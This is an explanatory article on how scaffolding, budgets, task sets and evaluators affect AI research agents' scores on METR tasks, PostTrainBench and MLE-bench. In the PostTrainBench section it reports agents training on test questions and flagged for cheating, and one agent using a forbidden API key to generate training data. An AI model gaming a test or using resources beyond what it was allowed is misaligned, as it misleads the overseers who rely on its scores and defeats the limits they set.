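# Scaffolding and raw capability in tests of AI research agents

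## What an agent's score measures

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web, and keep going until it finishes a task. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks test research. For example, an agent receives a machine learning problem, some hardware, and a time limit, and a program scores what it produces.

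An agent's score depends on the model (the trained network with its fixed weights), the software around it (the scaffold, or harness), and how much computing the run may use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, but published tables usually list the scores under the model's name.

The distinction between scaffolding and raw capability matters most for compute-only tests, which give an agent a task, a machine, general tools and a deadline, but don't specify a method. If software built for the task would get much more out of the same model, a low score on one of these tests is weak evidence about what AI systems can do in research.

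### One run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Other agents differ in detail but have much the same structure. Suppose the task is to retrain an image classifier to recognise dishes of food.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on what the sandbox permits, the current directory and finally the task. The model reads this text and returns either a message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command that lists the files. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. The model may next ask to write a training script, then to run it, and then to fix the line that crashed.

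In Codex, the loop ends when the model sends a message without requesting a tool. A test usually adds its own stopping rules, such as a limit on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), hours or steps. An evaluator then scores what the run produced. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

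Every pass through the loop lengthens the prompt, so a long run can exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Once the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits the result of an early experiment, the model no longer has the result unless the agent saved it to a file.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. The full state of the run at step t is s_t. The model receives only c(s_t), an extract that the scaffold builds from that state, and uses it to produce an action a_t. The scaffold then combines the state, the action and the resulting observation into s_(t+1). The paper concludes that error recovery and coherence over long runs are properties of the scaffold and not of the model. That seems too strong. A model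 in a very plain loop can read an error message and try something else, or keep notes in a file, without any code that prompts it to. The scaffold provides the means to do these things, but how well the model uses them depends partly on the model.

### Five things behind one number

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as a function of model and harness. For research agents it helps to spell out three more arguments:

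score = f(model, scaffold, budget, task set, evaluator)

The score here is an average over runs, because runs with identical settings can end differently. METR (2024), which measures what AI agents can do, warns in its example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities that results can vary widely even with the same agent and prompt and a sampling temperature of zero.

Changing only the scaffold can affect an agent's score as much as changing only the model, which is what most readers assume a leaderboard does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, reports that switching only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

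The budget covers time, tokens, money, hardware, attempts and calls to the evaluator. A score shows performance at only one budget, and a larger budget doesn't always raise it. In a check of its own methods, METR (2026) raised the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. That check tested only one way of using the tokens, in one long run, and a scaffold that used them for parallel attempts might do better.

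METR's time horizon is the clearest example of how much an agent's score depends on the task set. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It computed that interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks.

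The evaluator can be a test suite, an answer key, another model or a person, and all of them sometimes give wrong scores. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 served the customer better by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed the test as written. METR found that scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored those runs.

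An agent's score can also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut responses short or returned errors. These faults affect the published score even though the test isn't meant to measure them.

A scaffold's effect on the score also depends on the model, so nobody can work out the scaffold's share once and subtract it from every model's score. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's two standard scaffolds and GPT-5 did better in the other. Training is one likely reason. *DCAS* (2026) reports that coding models score lower outside the scaffold they were trained on.

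### Why nobody observes raw capability

A model without a scaffold can only emit text and cannot run an experiment. Even a compute-only test therefore includes a loop, some tools and a policy for long contexts. Someone has to choose each of these, so the score does not measure "raw capability" if that term means what the model can do without a scaffold.

METR's comparison of four general-purpose scaffolds gives an idea of the range:

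- ReAct takes one action, looks at the result and repeats.
- Triframe has one copy of the model advise before every action, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It executes only the highest-rated one.
- Codex is a simple loop again, with a better file editor and far more elaborate prompts.
- Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan next steps.

METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. None of these four scaffolds contains a method for any particular research task. The choice among competent general scaffolds may therefore matter little, at least on METR's task suite and for those models.

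The word "competent" matters because a plain scaffold can lower a score, just as an elaborate one can raise it. In earlier experiments with GPT-4, METR (2024) found that AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built on the LangChain library did noticeably worse than its own very basic agent with the same model.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to test results to estimate each language model's ability separately from the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, these estimates correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from a single fixed scaffold. This suggests that the method is useful for ranking models, though the average model had run in only about three scaffolds. The estimates also depend on which scaffolds people happened to try, so they can't show how well a model would have done in an untried one.

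Evaluators can try to get better performance from a model through prompts, tools, scaffolds, a larger budget or further training. This is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is really a claim about a test configuration.

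The gap must be measured against a reference point, because further improvement is always possible. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims for the capabilities that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but treats the appropriate amount of effort as an open question. A more practical check, from METR's protocol, is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score.

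METR sorts agents' failures into three kinds in its guidelines. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task. For example, a bug might cut off the instructions, or the agent might submit its work without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on the current task but hurts on others. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix all spurious failures, even those that appear only in the final test, but should use a separate set of practice tasks to work on real failures. Without separate tasks, an apparent improvement in elicitation could come only from fitting the scaffold to the test. METR presented the guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

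In METR's GPT-4 experiments, OpenAI's post-training raised the share of tasks that the same basic agent completed from 5% to 30%. METR's better tools and prompts, plus a learned rater that picked the best of eight proposed actions, added another 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Those models are old, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that the effect of scaffolding need not shrink as models improve.

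### From a single answer to a search system

The set-ups in use form a ladder, ordered by how much the scaffold contributes.

At the lowest level of scaffolding, the model gives a single answer to a single prompt. At the next level, the model works as a general agent in an all-purpose scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with a shell, files and perhaps web access, and has to find its own approach. A specialised scaffold supplies the approach for one kind of task through a fixed workflow, dedicated tools or stored advice from experts, so some of the agent's apparent skill is knowledge that people put into the scaffold.

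A search system is a specialised scaffold that has the model propose many candidate solutions, scores them automatically and builds on some of them. In one type, evolutionary search, the scaffold keeps a population of programs and prompts the model to alter or combine selected ones. Search systems need an evaluator they can call during the run, which some tests do not allow. METR left two published search methods out of its GPT-4 experiments because they rely on making several submissions and getting feedback on each, which its tasks did not permit.

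The rungs shade into one another. Triframe, which METR uses as a general scaffold, runs a small search before every action.

Systems that update the model's own weights during the task do not belong on the ladder, because the model changes during the test and no comparison can hold it fixed. An agent whose task is to train another model stays on the ladder, since its own weights do not change. So does a model that its developers fine-tuned before the test began, although strictly it is a different model from the one they started with.

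### Ten attempts at ten per cent

Much of the advantage of the upper rungs comes from making more attempts, and the arithmetic is short. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

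An agent's average success rate on a benchmark does not determine how much repeated attempts will raise its score. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines pass@k as an average over problems, each with its own success probability. If an agent has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts raise the average to 65%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, its average starts at 10% and stays there after ten attempts. Ten attempts can raise an average of 10% to at most 65%, because the chance of at least one success rises more slowly as the chance per attempt grows.

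The bigger condition is that something must recognise the right attempt. Choosing one of the ten at random brings the chance of success back to 10%. An imperfect evaluator does better than random choice but worse than a perfect evaluator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that submits a random candidate from those the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts every correct attempt and one in five wrong ones, an accepted candidate is correct with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 36%. Ten attempts then give an overall success rate of about 34%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 36%.

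*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that with enough samples, at least one answer was almost always correct, but the usual methods of choosing an answer stopped improving before 100 samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that few fields have a sound way to check answers: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. Even a test suite is finite, so wrong code can pass it. Some machine-learning research comes close to having such a check, because researchers can score every candidate on held-out data. Whether an idea is new or an experiment is convincing is much harder to check.

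Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one, so a search system may beat a single run of a general agent because of the extra spending rather than the search. Separating the two effects requires a comparison in which the model, tasks, budget and supplied knowledge are the same and only the scaffold differs.

### Three questions, three tests

People bring at least three questions to a score, and the same test rarely serves them all.

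According to Epoch AI, running every model in one standard scaffold is usually enough to show which model is better. Strictly speaking, the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold, so *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

Others want to know the most a system could achieve, which is the usual question when assessing danger. The models don't need equal treatment for this purpose. Each should get the best scaffold anyone can find for it, a generous budget and serious elicitation. The result is still a lower bound on what the system could achieve, since nobody can try every scaffold.

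A buyer wants to know how a product performs, and the scaffold is part of what they are buying, so the test should run the product as it ships. Giving it ten tries and having a perfect judge pick the best one would overstate its performance. For agents that customers rely on, Anthropic suggests a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

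A compute-only test that runs every model in the same general agent is a reasonable way to compare models, but its score is only a lower bound on the most a system could achieve. How much higher a system could score probably depends a good deal on the task, especially on whether a search system would have a useful evaluator.

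## PostTrainBench: ten hours on one GPU, with and without a training system

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but often ignores instructions or answers in the wrong form. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mostly through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

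*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. It is an almost pure compute-only test. Other groups have since run specialised scaffolds on the same tasks, in several cases with a model that also has a score in a general scaffold.

### What the agent has to do

The agent receives a small base model, a target test and one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, for ten hours. It must hand in a trained version of the model that scores as high as possible on the target test. There are four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven tests, which makes 28 tasks:

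- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
- GSM8K: school arithmetic in words
- GPQA: graduate-level science, multiple choice
- HumanEval: short Python functions
- BFCL: function calling, which means writing a correctly formed request to a software tool
- Arena-Hard: creative writing, with another model as judge
- HealthBench: conversations about health, also with a model as judge

The agent can search the web, and it can run a script that scores its current model on the target test. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested method. It may not train on the test's questions or answers, change the scoring script, or submit anything not trained from the given base model. After the run, a judge (GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI) checks the agent's code for cheating. If it finds any, the run gets the untrained base model's score.

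In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python for HumanEval. The agent first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. It then found a public set of coding exercises and wrote a training script, including a filter for examples that resembled the test. It started training on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. The command timed out 38% of the way through, with just under four hours of the run left. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, and the model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent began a final round on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

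### How the weighted score works

Rank and colleagues first average an agent's results on each test over the four base models. They then combine the seven averages with weights that depend on how far apart two reference points are. One is the base models' own average on test i, written b_i here, and the other is the average of the official instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers released, o_i. The weight is

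w_i = 1 / (o_i − b_i)

divided by the sum of all seven weights, so that they add up to 1. On BFCL the base models score 1.5% and the official versions 85.0%, and the weight is 0.075. On AIME the range is only 1.7% to 29.2%, and the weight is 0.227. One percentage point on AIME therefore counts three times as much as one on BFCL.

The weights have a convenient consequence. If f_i is the share of the gap that the agent closes on test i, so that f_i = (s_i − b_i) / (o_i − b_i), then weight times gap is the same for every test and the total becomes

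score = 7.5 + 6.2 × (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_7)

The untrained models score 7.5 and the official versions score 51.1. Each of the seven tests accounts for an equal share of that difference, so an agent that closes the whole gap on any one test gains about 6.2 points, whether the gap is 27 percentage points or 84.

This makes the overall score sensitive to a few answers. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer from one of the four trained models adds about 0.2 points to the overall score.

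### The first results

Opus 4.6 in Claude Code came first, averaging 23.2% over three runs of each task, with a standard deviation of 1.8. It closed a little over a third of the gap between the base models and the official versions.

Much of that gap has to do with answer format. On GPQA, the base models average 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because they often answer in a format the scoring script doesn't accept. When Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, without any training, the same models scored 18.1%.

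Opus 4.6 beat that figure by 5.1 points, all of them from function calling. The models it trained scored 75.9% on BFCL, the function-calling test, compared with 1.7% for the base models with examples in the prompt. That difference is worth 5.5 points in the weighted total. On the other six tests combined, its models did slightly worse than the base models with examples. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because their models had to answer without examples on most tests.

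Agents did beat the official versions on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling test, while Google's own version scores 67%. But Google was training a model for general use, and the agent only had to improve function calling. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the total score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The total covers 28 tasks, but in each one the agent trains a model for a single test, so no agent had to produce one model that was good at all seven.

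The total also depends on whether the agent follows the rules. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 for training on test material 12 times in 84 runs, and eight of those flags concerned HumanEval. If those eight belong to separate runs, two thirds of its HumanEval runs were given the base model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL test questions because the public dataset includes them in a part labelled "train". A scaffold that warned the agent about this could raise its score without making it better at training models.

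### Runs that end with nothing to submit

Rank and colleagues ran three models in their makers' scaffolds and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% in Gemini CLI and 14.9% in OpenCode. Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both, with 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode.

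The scores in the makers' scaffolds are averages over three runs, but all three OpenCode scores come from one run of each task. The standard deviation for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was 4.5 points, so despite the apparent tie, the true difference could be several points in either direction. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance, but the 12-point drop for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is hard to explain by chance.

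That drop took the agent down to the level of the untrained models. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), who reprint the result, mark four of its seven test averages as including runs in which the agent submitted no model. Those runs receive the base model's score. The low score in OpenCode therefore largely reflects unfinished jobs, and is weak evidence of how well the model chooses data or training methods.

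Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In OpenCode it scored 7.5%, no better than the untrained models. They then built a light scaffold that can run long jobs in the background, includes written advice on the steps of post-training, and has a subagent that watches the training log and checks that the finished model exists. GLM-4.7 scored 21.6% in this scaffold, so the compute-only result of 7.5% had greatly understated what the model could do.

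Other agents finish the job but stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually ended their runs after two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model deliberates. Within each scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit, but agents often stopped well before the tenth hour, and the researchers dropped the experiment. Much of this looks like what METR calls spurious failure, which is easy to fix. The benchmark's prompt includes the time limit but no instruction to use all of it.

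### Writing down an engineer's routine

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) left the agent in its usual scaffold and added instructions and scripts based on how experienced engineers train models. These additions have four parts, which the paper calls interfaces.

The data interface requires the agent to study the scoring script before writing any training examples, so that the examples match the form of the test. The agent must then check the finished dataset for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions. The training interface has the agent use one open-source toolkit, LlamaFactory, and run a small trial before any full run. Such a trial might well have exposed the 15-hour job in the HumanEval example. The evaluation interface has the agent run the official script, read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether each main kind of failure comes from the data, the training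 or the prompt format. The logging and planning interface has the agent record every round and aim the next one at a weakness it has observed.

The general instructions also address early stopping. They give the agent no condition for ending the run unless someone has set a target score.

With GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, the added material raised the score from 23.2% to 26.9%. In OpenCode, it raised the same model's score from 19.7% to 23.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues used an H20, a weaker Nvidia chip than the H100, but they report using the same hardware and time limit with and without their system. The model and budget were therefore close to matched, while the supplied knowledge differed.

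The gain for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI is small relative to the variation between runs. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the same model's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, so the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would be about 3.4 points. Changing only the reasoning effort moved GPT-5.3 Codex from 13.8% to 17.8%. The consistency of the gains is stronger evidence for AutoTrainess. Across three combinations of model and scaffold and four base models, the score rose in ten of twelve comparisons, and the two falls, both with Gemma, were about one point. The system needs a capable model, as Yu and colleagues got poor results with smaller ones such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

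To see what each part contributed, they removed the interfaces one at a time and repeated the seven tasks for Qwen3-4B:

| Set-up with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | Score on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Full AutoTrainess | 32.6 |
| Without the data interface | 29.1 |
| Bare agent, no interfaces | 26.7 |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1 |
| Without the evaluation interface | 24.0 |
| Without the training interface | 20.2 |

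Three of the four reduced versions did worse than the agent with no help at all. The four losses add up to 33 points, but the whole system gained only 5.9 over the bare agent, so the losses can't be the separate contributions of the parts. The parts probably depend on one another. The instructions take the agent through planning, data, training, evaluation and logging in a fixed order, and an agent with one step missing may be worse off than one free to improvise. For instance, when Yu and colleagues removed the evaluation interface, the failure rate of evaluation commands rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. An incomplete specialised scaffold can evidently understate a model's capability more than a plain general one does.

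### Who writes the training data

The best-known figure from Zhao and colleagues is 33.4%, for GLM-4.7 with ANDES, a tool that produces training data on request. This is almost 26 points higher than GLM-4.7 scored in OpenCode. The light scaffold without ANDES accounted for 14 of those points, so the tool accounts for at most the remaining 12.

The agent calls the tool with a description of a skill, a number of examples and, if needed, an answer format. The tool then draws a scenario from a tree of 72 topics and 1,182 scenarios, writes a question based on it, answers the question, then criticises and rewrites the answer. The agent receives the data with a report on how repetitive the batch is, which it uses to adjust its next request. When Zhao and colleagues removed this feedback, the score on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 30.4% to 26.8%. The scaffold without the tool had scored 19.5%, so the tool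 without feedback accounted for about two thirds of the gain on that model.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, runs every step inside the tool, so it writes this data instead of GLM-4.7. The 12 points therefore come from a system with two models, one of which teaches the small base model by example (distillation). Agents in the original benchmark did not have this resource. Some of the tests need an OpenAI key for the judging model, and Rank and colleagues forbid agents to use the key for anything else, to stop them from generating training data with it. One agent used it to generate training data anyway, after hours of failed training.

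The 33.4% still helps show what AI systems can achieve in ten hours. Rank and colleagues had predicted that teaching answer formats would make scores near 30% fairly easy to reach, and that getting close to the official versions would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. But the score is no evidence that GLM-4.7 had 12 more points of ability that the light scaffold failed to bring out. A fairer control would give the light scaffold direct access to GPT-4o, without the tree and the reports, or have GLM-4.7 write the data itself.

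### Planning from 300 papers

General agents used a narrow range of training methods in Rank and colleagues' tests. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, and always as a second step. Most agents kept rewriting the same training script with different data and settings.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) presents a scaffold designed to break this habit. Its developers collected over 300 papers on training data and methods, screened by citation counts and the prestige of the journal or conference. They stored short summaries in an index, with the details underneath. At the start of a run, a planning agent reads the index, opens the entries that seem relevant and lists candidate methods for the task. Three more agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change, one writes and runs the code, and one compares the result with an earlier version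 and records the lesson.

Each round changes only one component of an earlier pipeline. Suppose an agent adds worked reasoning to its examples and, in the same experiment, starts packing several examples into each training sequence. If the score rises, the agent can't tell which change helped, and it may keep one that hurt. Changing one component at a time takes more experiments but makes the effect of each change clearer.

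The system's four agents all run on GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code. The system scored 39.0%, against 31.7% for GLM-5.2 in plain Claude Code and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The planned runs changed their training objective or data source between consecutive experiments 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for runs in plain Claude Code.

Of the cases here, the 7.3-point gain with GLM-5.2 comes closest to a matched comparison at a high level of performance, but it has several weaknesses.

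The score for plain Claude Code comes from the public PostTrainBench results, not from a parallel run by the same team. BFCL alone accounts for 3.3 points of the gain, almost half, and the other six tests account for 4.0. On BFCL, GLM-5.2 in Claude Code reached 94% with one base model but only 31.7%, 31.0% and 35.0% with the other three. Averaging three runs would give these low scores if one run succeeded with about 94% and the other two were counted at the base model's score. If so, the plain agent could do the task and lost points because runs crashed or were disqualified. *TrainExplorer* states that it follows the official protocol, but it does not report the cheating judge's verdicts on its runs.

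Selection may also inflate the system's results, because it submits whichever model scored highest during its search on the same test that decides the final result. In one AIME experiment, its best score during the search was 33.3%, but none of the four base models finished above 26.7%. The final figures are lower because the developers scored each chosen model three more times and took the mean. This removes luck in a single measurement, but not any fit to those particular questions. General agents have the same script and can choose their submission the same way, but a system that tries more candidates benefits more.

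The budgets match only in hours and hardware. The benchmark does not cap spending on the model that runs the agent, and in the first tests this spending ranged from under $35 to about $910 for one pass through the benchmark. Four cooperating agents may well use more tokens than one, but the paper gives no token counts.

The developers also tested the system without each half of its design, though only for Qwen3-1.7B. The full system scored 37.8%. It scored 32.5% without the library and planning, slightly below plain Claude Code's 33.0%, and 34.2% with planning but without the one-change rule. Each half alone therefore made little difference, and most of the gain appeared only when the system had both good candidates and a clean way to compare them. These results come from one base model with no reported spread, so the exact split is not very reliable.

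A simpler search system supports the same reading. The developers adapted an existing method into Meta-Train, in which an agent repeatedly proposes a training strategy, trains, and evaluates. The agent can read the code, logs and scores of earlier attempts, but it has no library. With GLM-5.2, Meta-Train scored 32.9%, only 1.2 points above plain Claude Code. On BFCL with Gemma it ended at the base model's score, and a normal result there would have raised the overall score by about 1.5 points. Even allowing for that, the loop of attempts and feedback improved the score much less than the loop with a library did. That may be peculiar to this task, where one attempt can take hours. Systems that search over machine-learning code, the subject of the next section, can often make many more attempts.

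### A new scaffold or a new model

These gains can be compared with the public results, because successive models from the same company ran in the same general scaffold. The upper rows below change the scaffold and keep the agent's model fixed, while the lower rows change the model and keep the scaffold fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
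| Claude Code → Meta-Train | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 32.9 | +1.2 |
| Codex CLI → AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 23.2 | 26.9 | +3.7 |
| Claude Code → TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 | +7.3 |
| OpenCode → AutoTrainess | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1 | 19.6 | +7.5 |
| Light scaffold → ANDES tool (with GPT-4o) | GLM-4.7 | 21.6 | 33.4 | +11.8 |
| OpenCode → light scaffold | GLM-4.7 | 7.5 | 21.6 | +14.1 |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 17.1 | 23.2 | +6.1 |
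| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 23.2 | 28.6 | +5.4 |
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 28.6 | 32.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 19.0 | 27.2 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 27.2 | 36.2 | +9.0 |

For a model that already finishes its runs, a good specialised scaffold improved the score roughly as much as moving to the next model release. GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess scored about the same as GPT-5.5 without it. The two very large gains came from special cases. In one, the model had been failing to submit anything, and in the other, the tool brought in a second model.

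In plain Claude Code, the score almost doubled from 17.1% with Opus 4.5 to 32.9% with Opus 4.8. That is a bigger gain than any specialised scaffold brought to a working agent using only its own model. Some of the gain may come from changes to the general scaffolds, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep updating Claude Code and Codex CLI. In the leaderboard results reproduced in *TrainExplorer*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first among the general agents, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 (32.0%).

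GPT-5.4 also has three different scores for much the same set-up. Rank and colleagues report 20.2%, the later copy of the leaderboard lists 19.0%, and Yu and colleagues measured 23.2% on a weaker chip. This 4.2-point spread is larger than the gain from AutoTrainess. If Yu and colleagues had taken their baseline from the leaderboard instead of running it themselves, their system would have appeared to add almost eight points.

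### How much of the gain people supplied

The three systems differ in how much they tell the model and how much they bring out what it already knows.

AutoTrainess consists almost entirely of supplied knowledge. Yu and colleagues say they aimed to turn human experience into explicit rules. Some rules, such as testing a script on a little data first or not stopping early, are general enough that a good prompt for any long task might include them. Others are specific to this kind of test, above all the advice to copy the exact format of its questions and answers. In the researchers' analysis of which actions preceded improvements, training data close to the benchmark and changes to the prompt template ranked near the top.

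The TrainExplorer library is harder to classify. A general agent in PostTrainBench has unrestricted web access and could find most of the same papers, so the library may contain little that the agent couldn't find itself. But people chose the papers, and the developers appear to have collected them in advance, since their list of what counts towards the ten hours starts with planning. An agent that wanted the same overview would have to spend part of its ten hours reading 300 papers while the GPU sat idle.

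Whether such help should count depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants to know whether a model could work out post-training for itself should subtract it. Subtracting it makes little sense when estimating how much AI systems can speed up this work in practice, because a laboratory would give its agents every note and script it has. Anyone reading a published score needs to know which kind of help went into it, as discussed in the later section on reporting.

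Putting the TrainExplorer library in a plain agent's working directory as ordinary files, and telling the agent to use the full ten hours, would separate the two effects better than any of the removals described above. If GLM-5.2 in Claude Code then scored close to 39%, the gain would come from the knowledge and the time. If it stayed near 32%, that would suggest the gain comes from how the system organises its experiments.

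It is also unclear how much the strongest models would gain, because none of the three teams reports a run with GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8 inside its system. A model that already plans well may benefit less from a prescribed routine, in which case its compute-only score is closer to the best it can reach. But GLM-5.2 came within about a point of Opus 4.8 in plain Claude Code and still gained seven points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2% may therefore be several points below what it could reach in ten hours with a better scaffold. Even TrainExplorer's 39.0% is 12 points below the official versions, whose developers had far more computing power and needed one model to do everything.

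## Machine-learning engineering: tree search and repeated attempts

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive a dataset and a task, such as predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the date and the weather, and compete for the best score on a fixed metric. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. Developers of search systems have since used it heavily, so several models have scores in more than one scaffold.

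The agent receives the competition's description and data. It has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a fairly modest data-centre GPU, to produce a file of predictions. A grading program scores the file, works out where it would have ranked among the human entrants, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires finishing in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams entered, or in the top 40% if fewer than 250 did. The main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal. The 22 easiest competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, a version that is cheaper to run.

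Agents in PostTrainBench can run the final test as often as they like, but agents in MLE-bench can only check whether their file has the right format. To compare two of its own solutions, an MLE-bench agent has to set aside some training data and score them on that. The resulting validation scores can differ from the scores on the final test.

### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in two general agents, OpenHands and MLAB, and in AIDE, a search system that the company Weco AI built for this kind of problem. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. With o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, in AIDE, the rate rose to 16.9%. Changing the scaffold from OpenHands to AIDE roughly doubled the medal rate, as did changing the model from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

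GPT-4o submitted a valid file almost as often in OpenHands (52.0% of attempts) as in AIDE (54.9%), so AIDE's advantage was mostly in the quality of the predictions. AIDE did better partly because it used more of its time. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The researchers had also rewritten the description of MLAB's "Final Answer" tool to discourage this. AIDE keeps requesting improvements until time runs out or it has 500 candidate solutions, so the model doesn't decide when to stop.

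The agents therefore had the same time limit but used different amounts of time, so the comparison can't show how much of AIDE's lead came from its search method. Extra hardware made little difference for a similar reason. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU and 10.2% with two, and the logs that the researchers read contained no attempt to use the second GPU.

### How AIDE searches

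Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search for the program with the highest validation score. AIDE stores every program it tries in a tree. Each node holds one Python script and its score, and each branch leads from a script to a revision of it. One round of the search looks like this:

1. The search policy, a fixed rule in the scaffold, picks a script s from the tree T.
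2. The scaffold sends the model that script with a short summary of earlier attempts, Σ(T), and the model writes a new script, s′ = f(s, Σ(T)).
3. The scaffold runs s′ and records its validation score, h(s′).
4. The scaffold adds s′ to the tree as a child of s.

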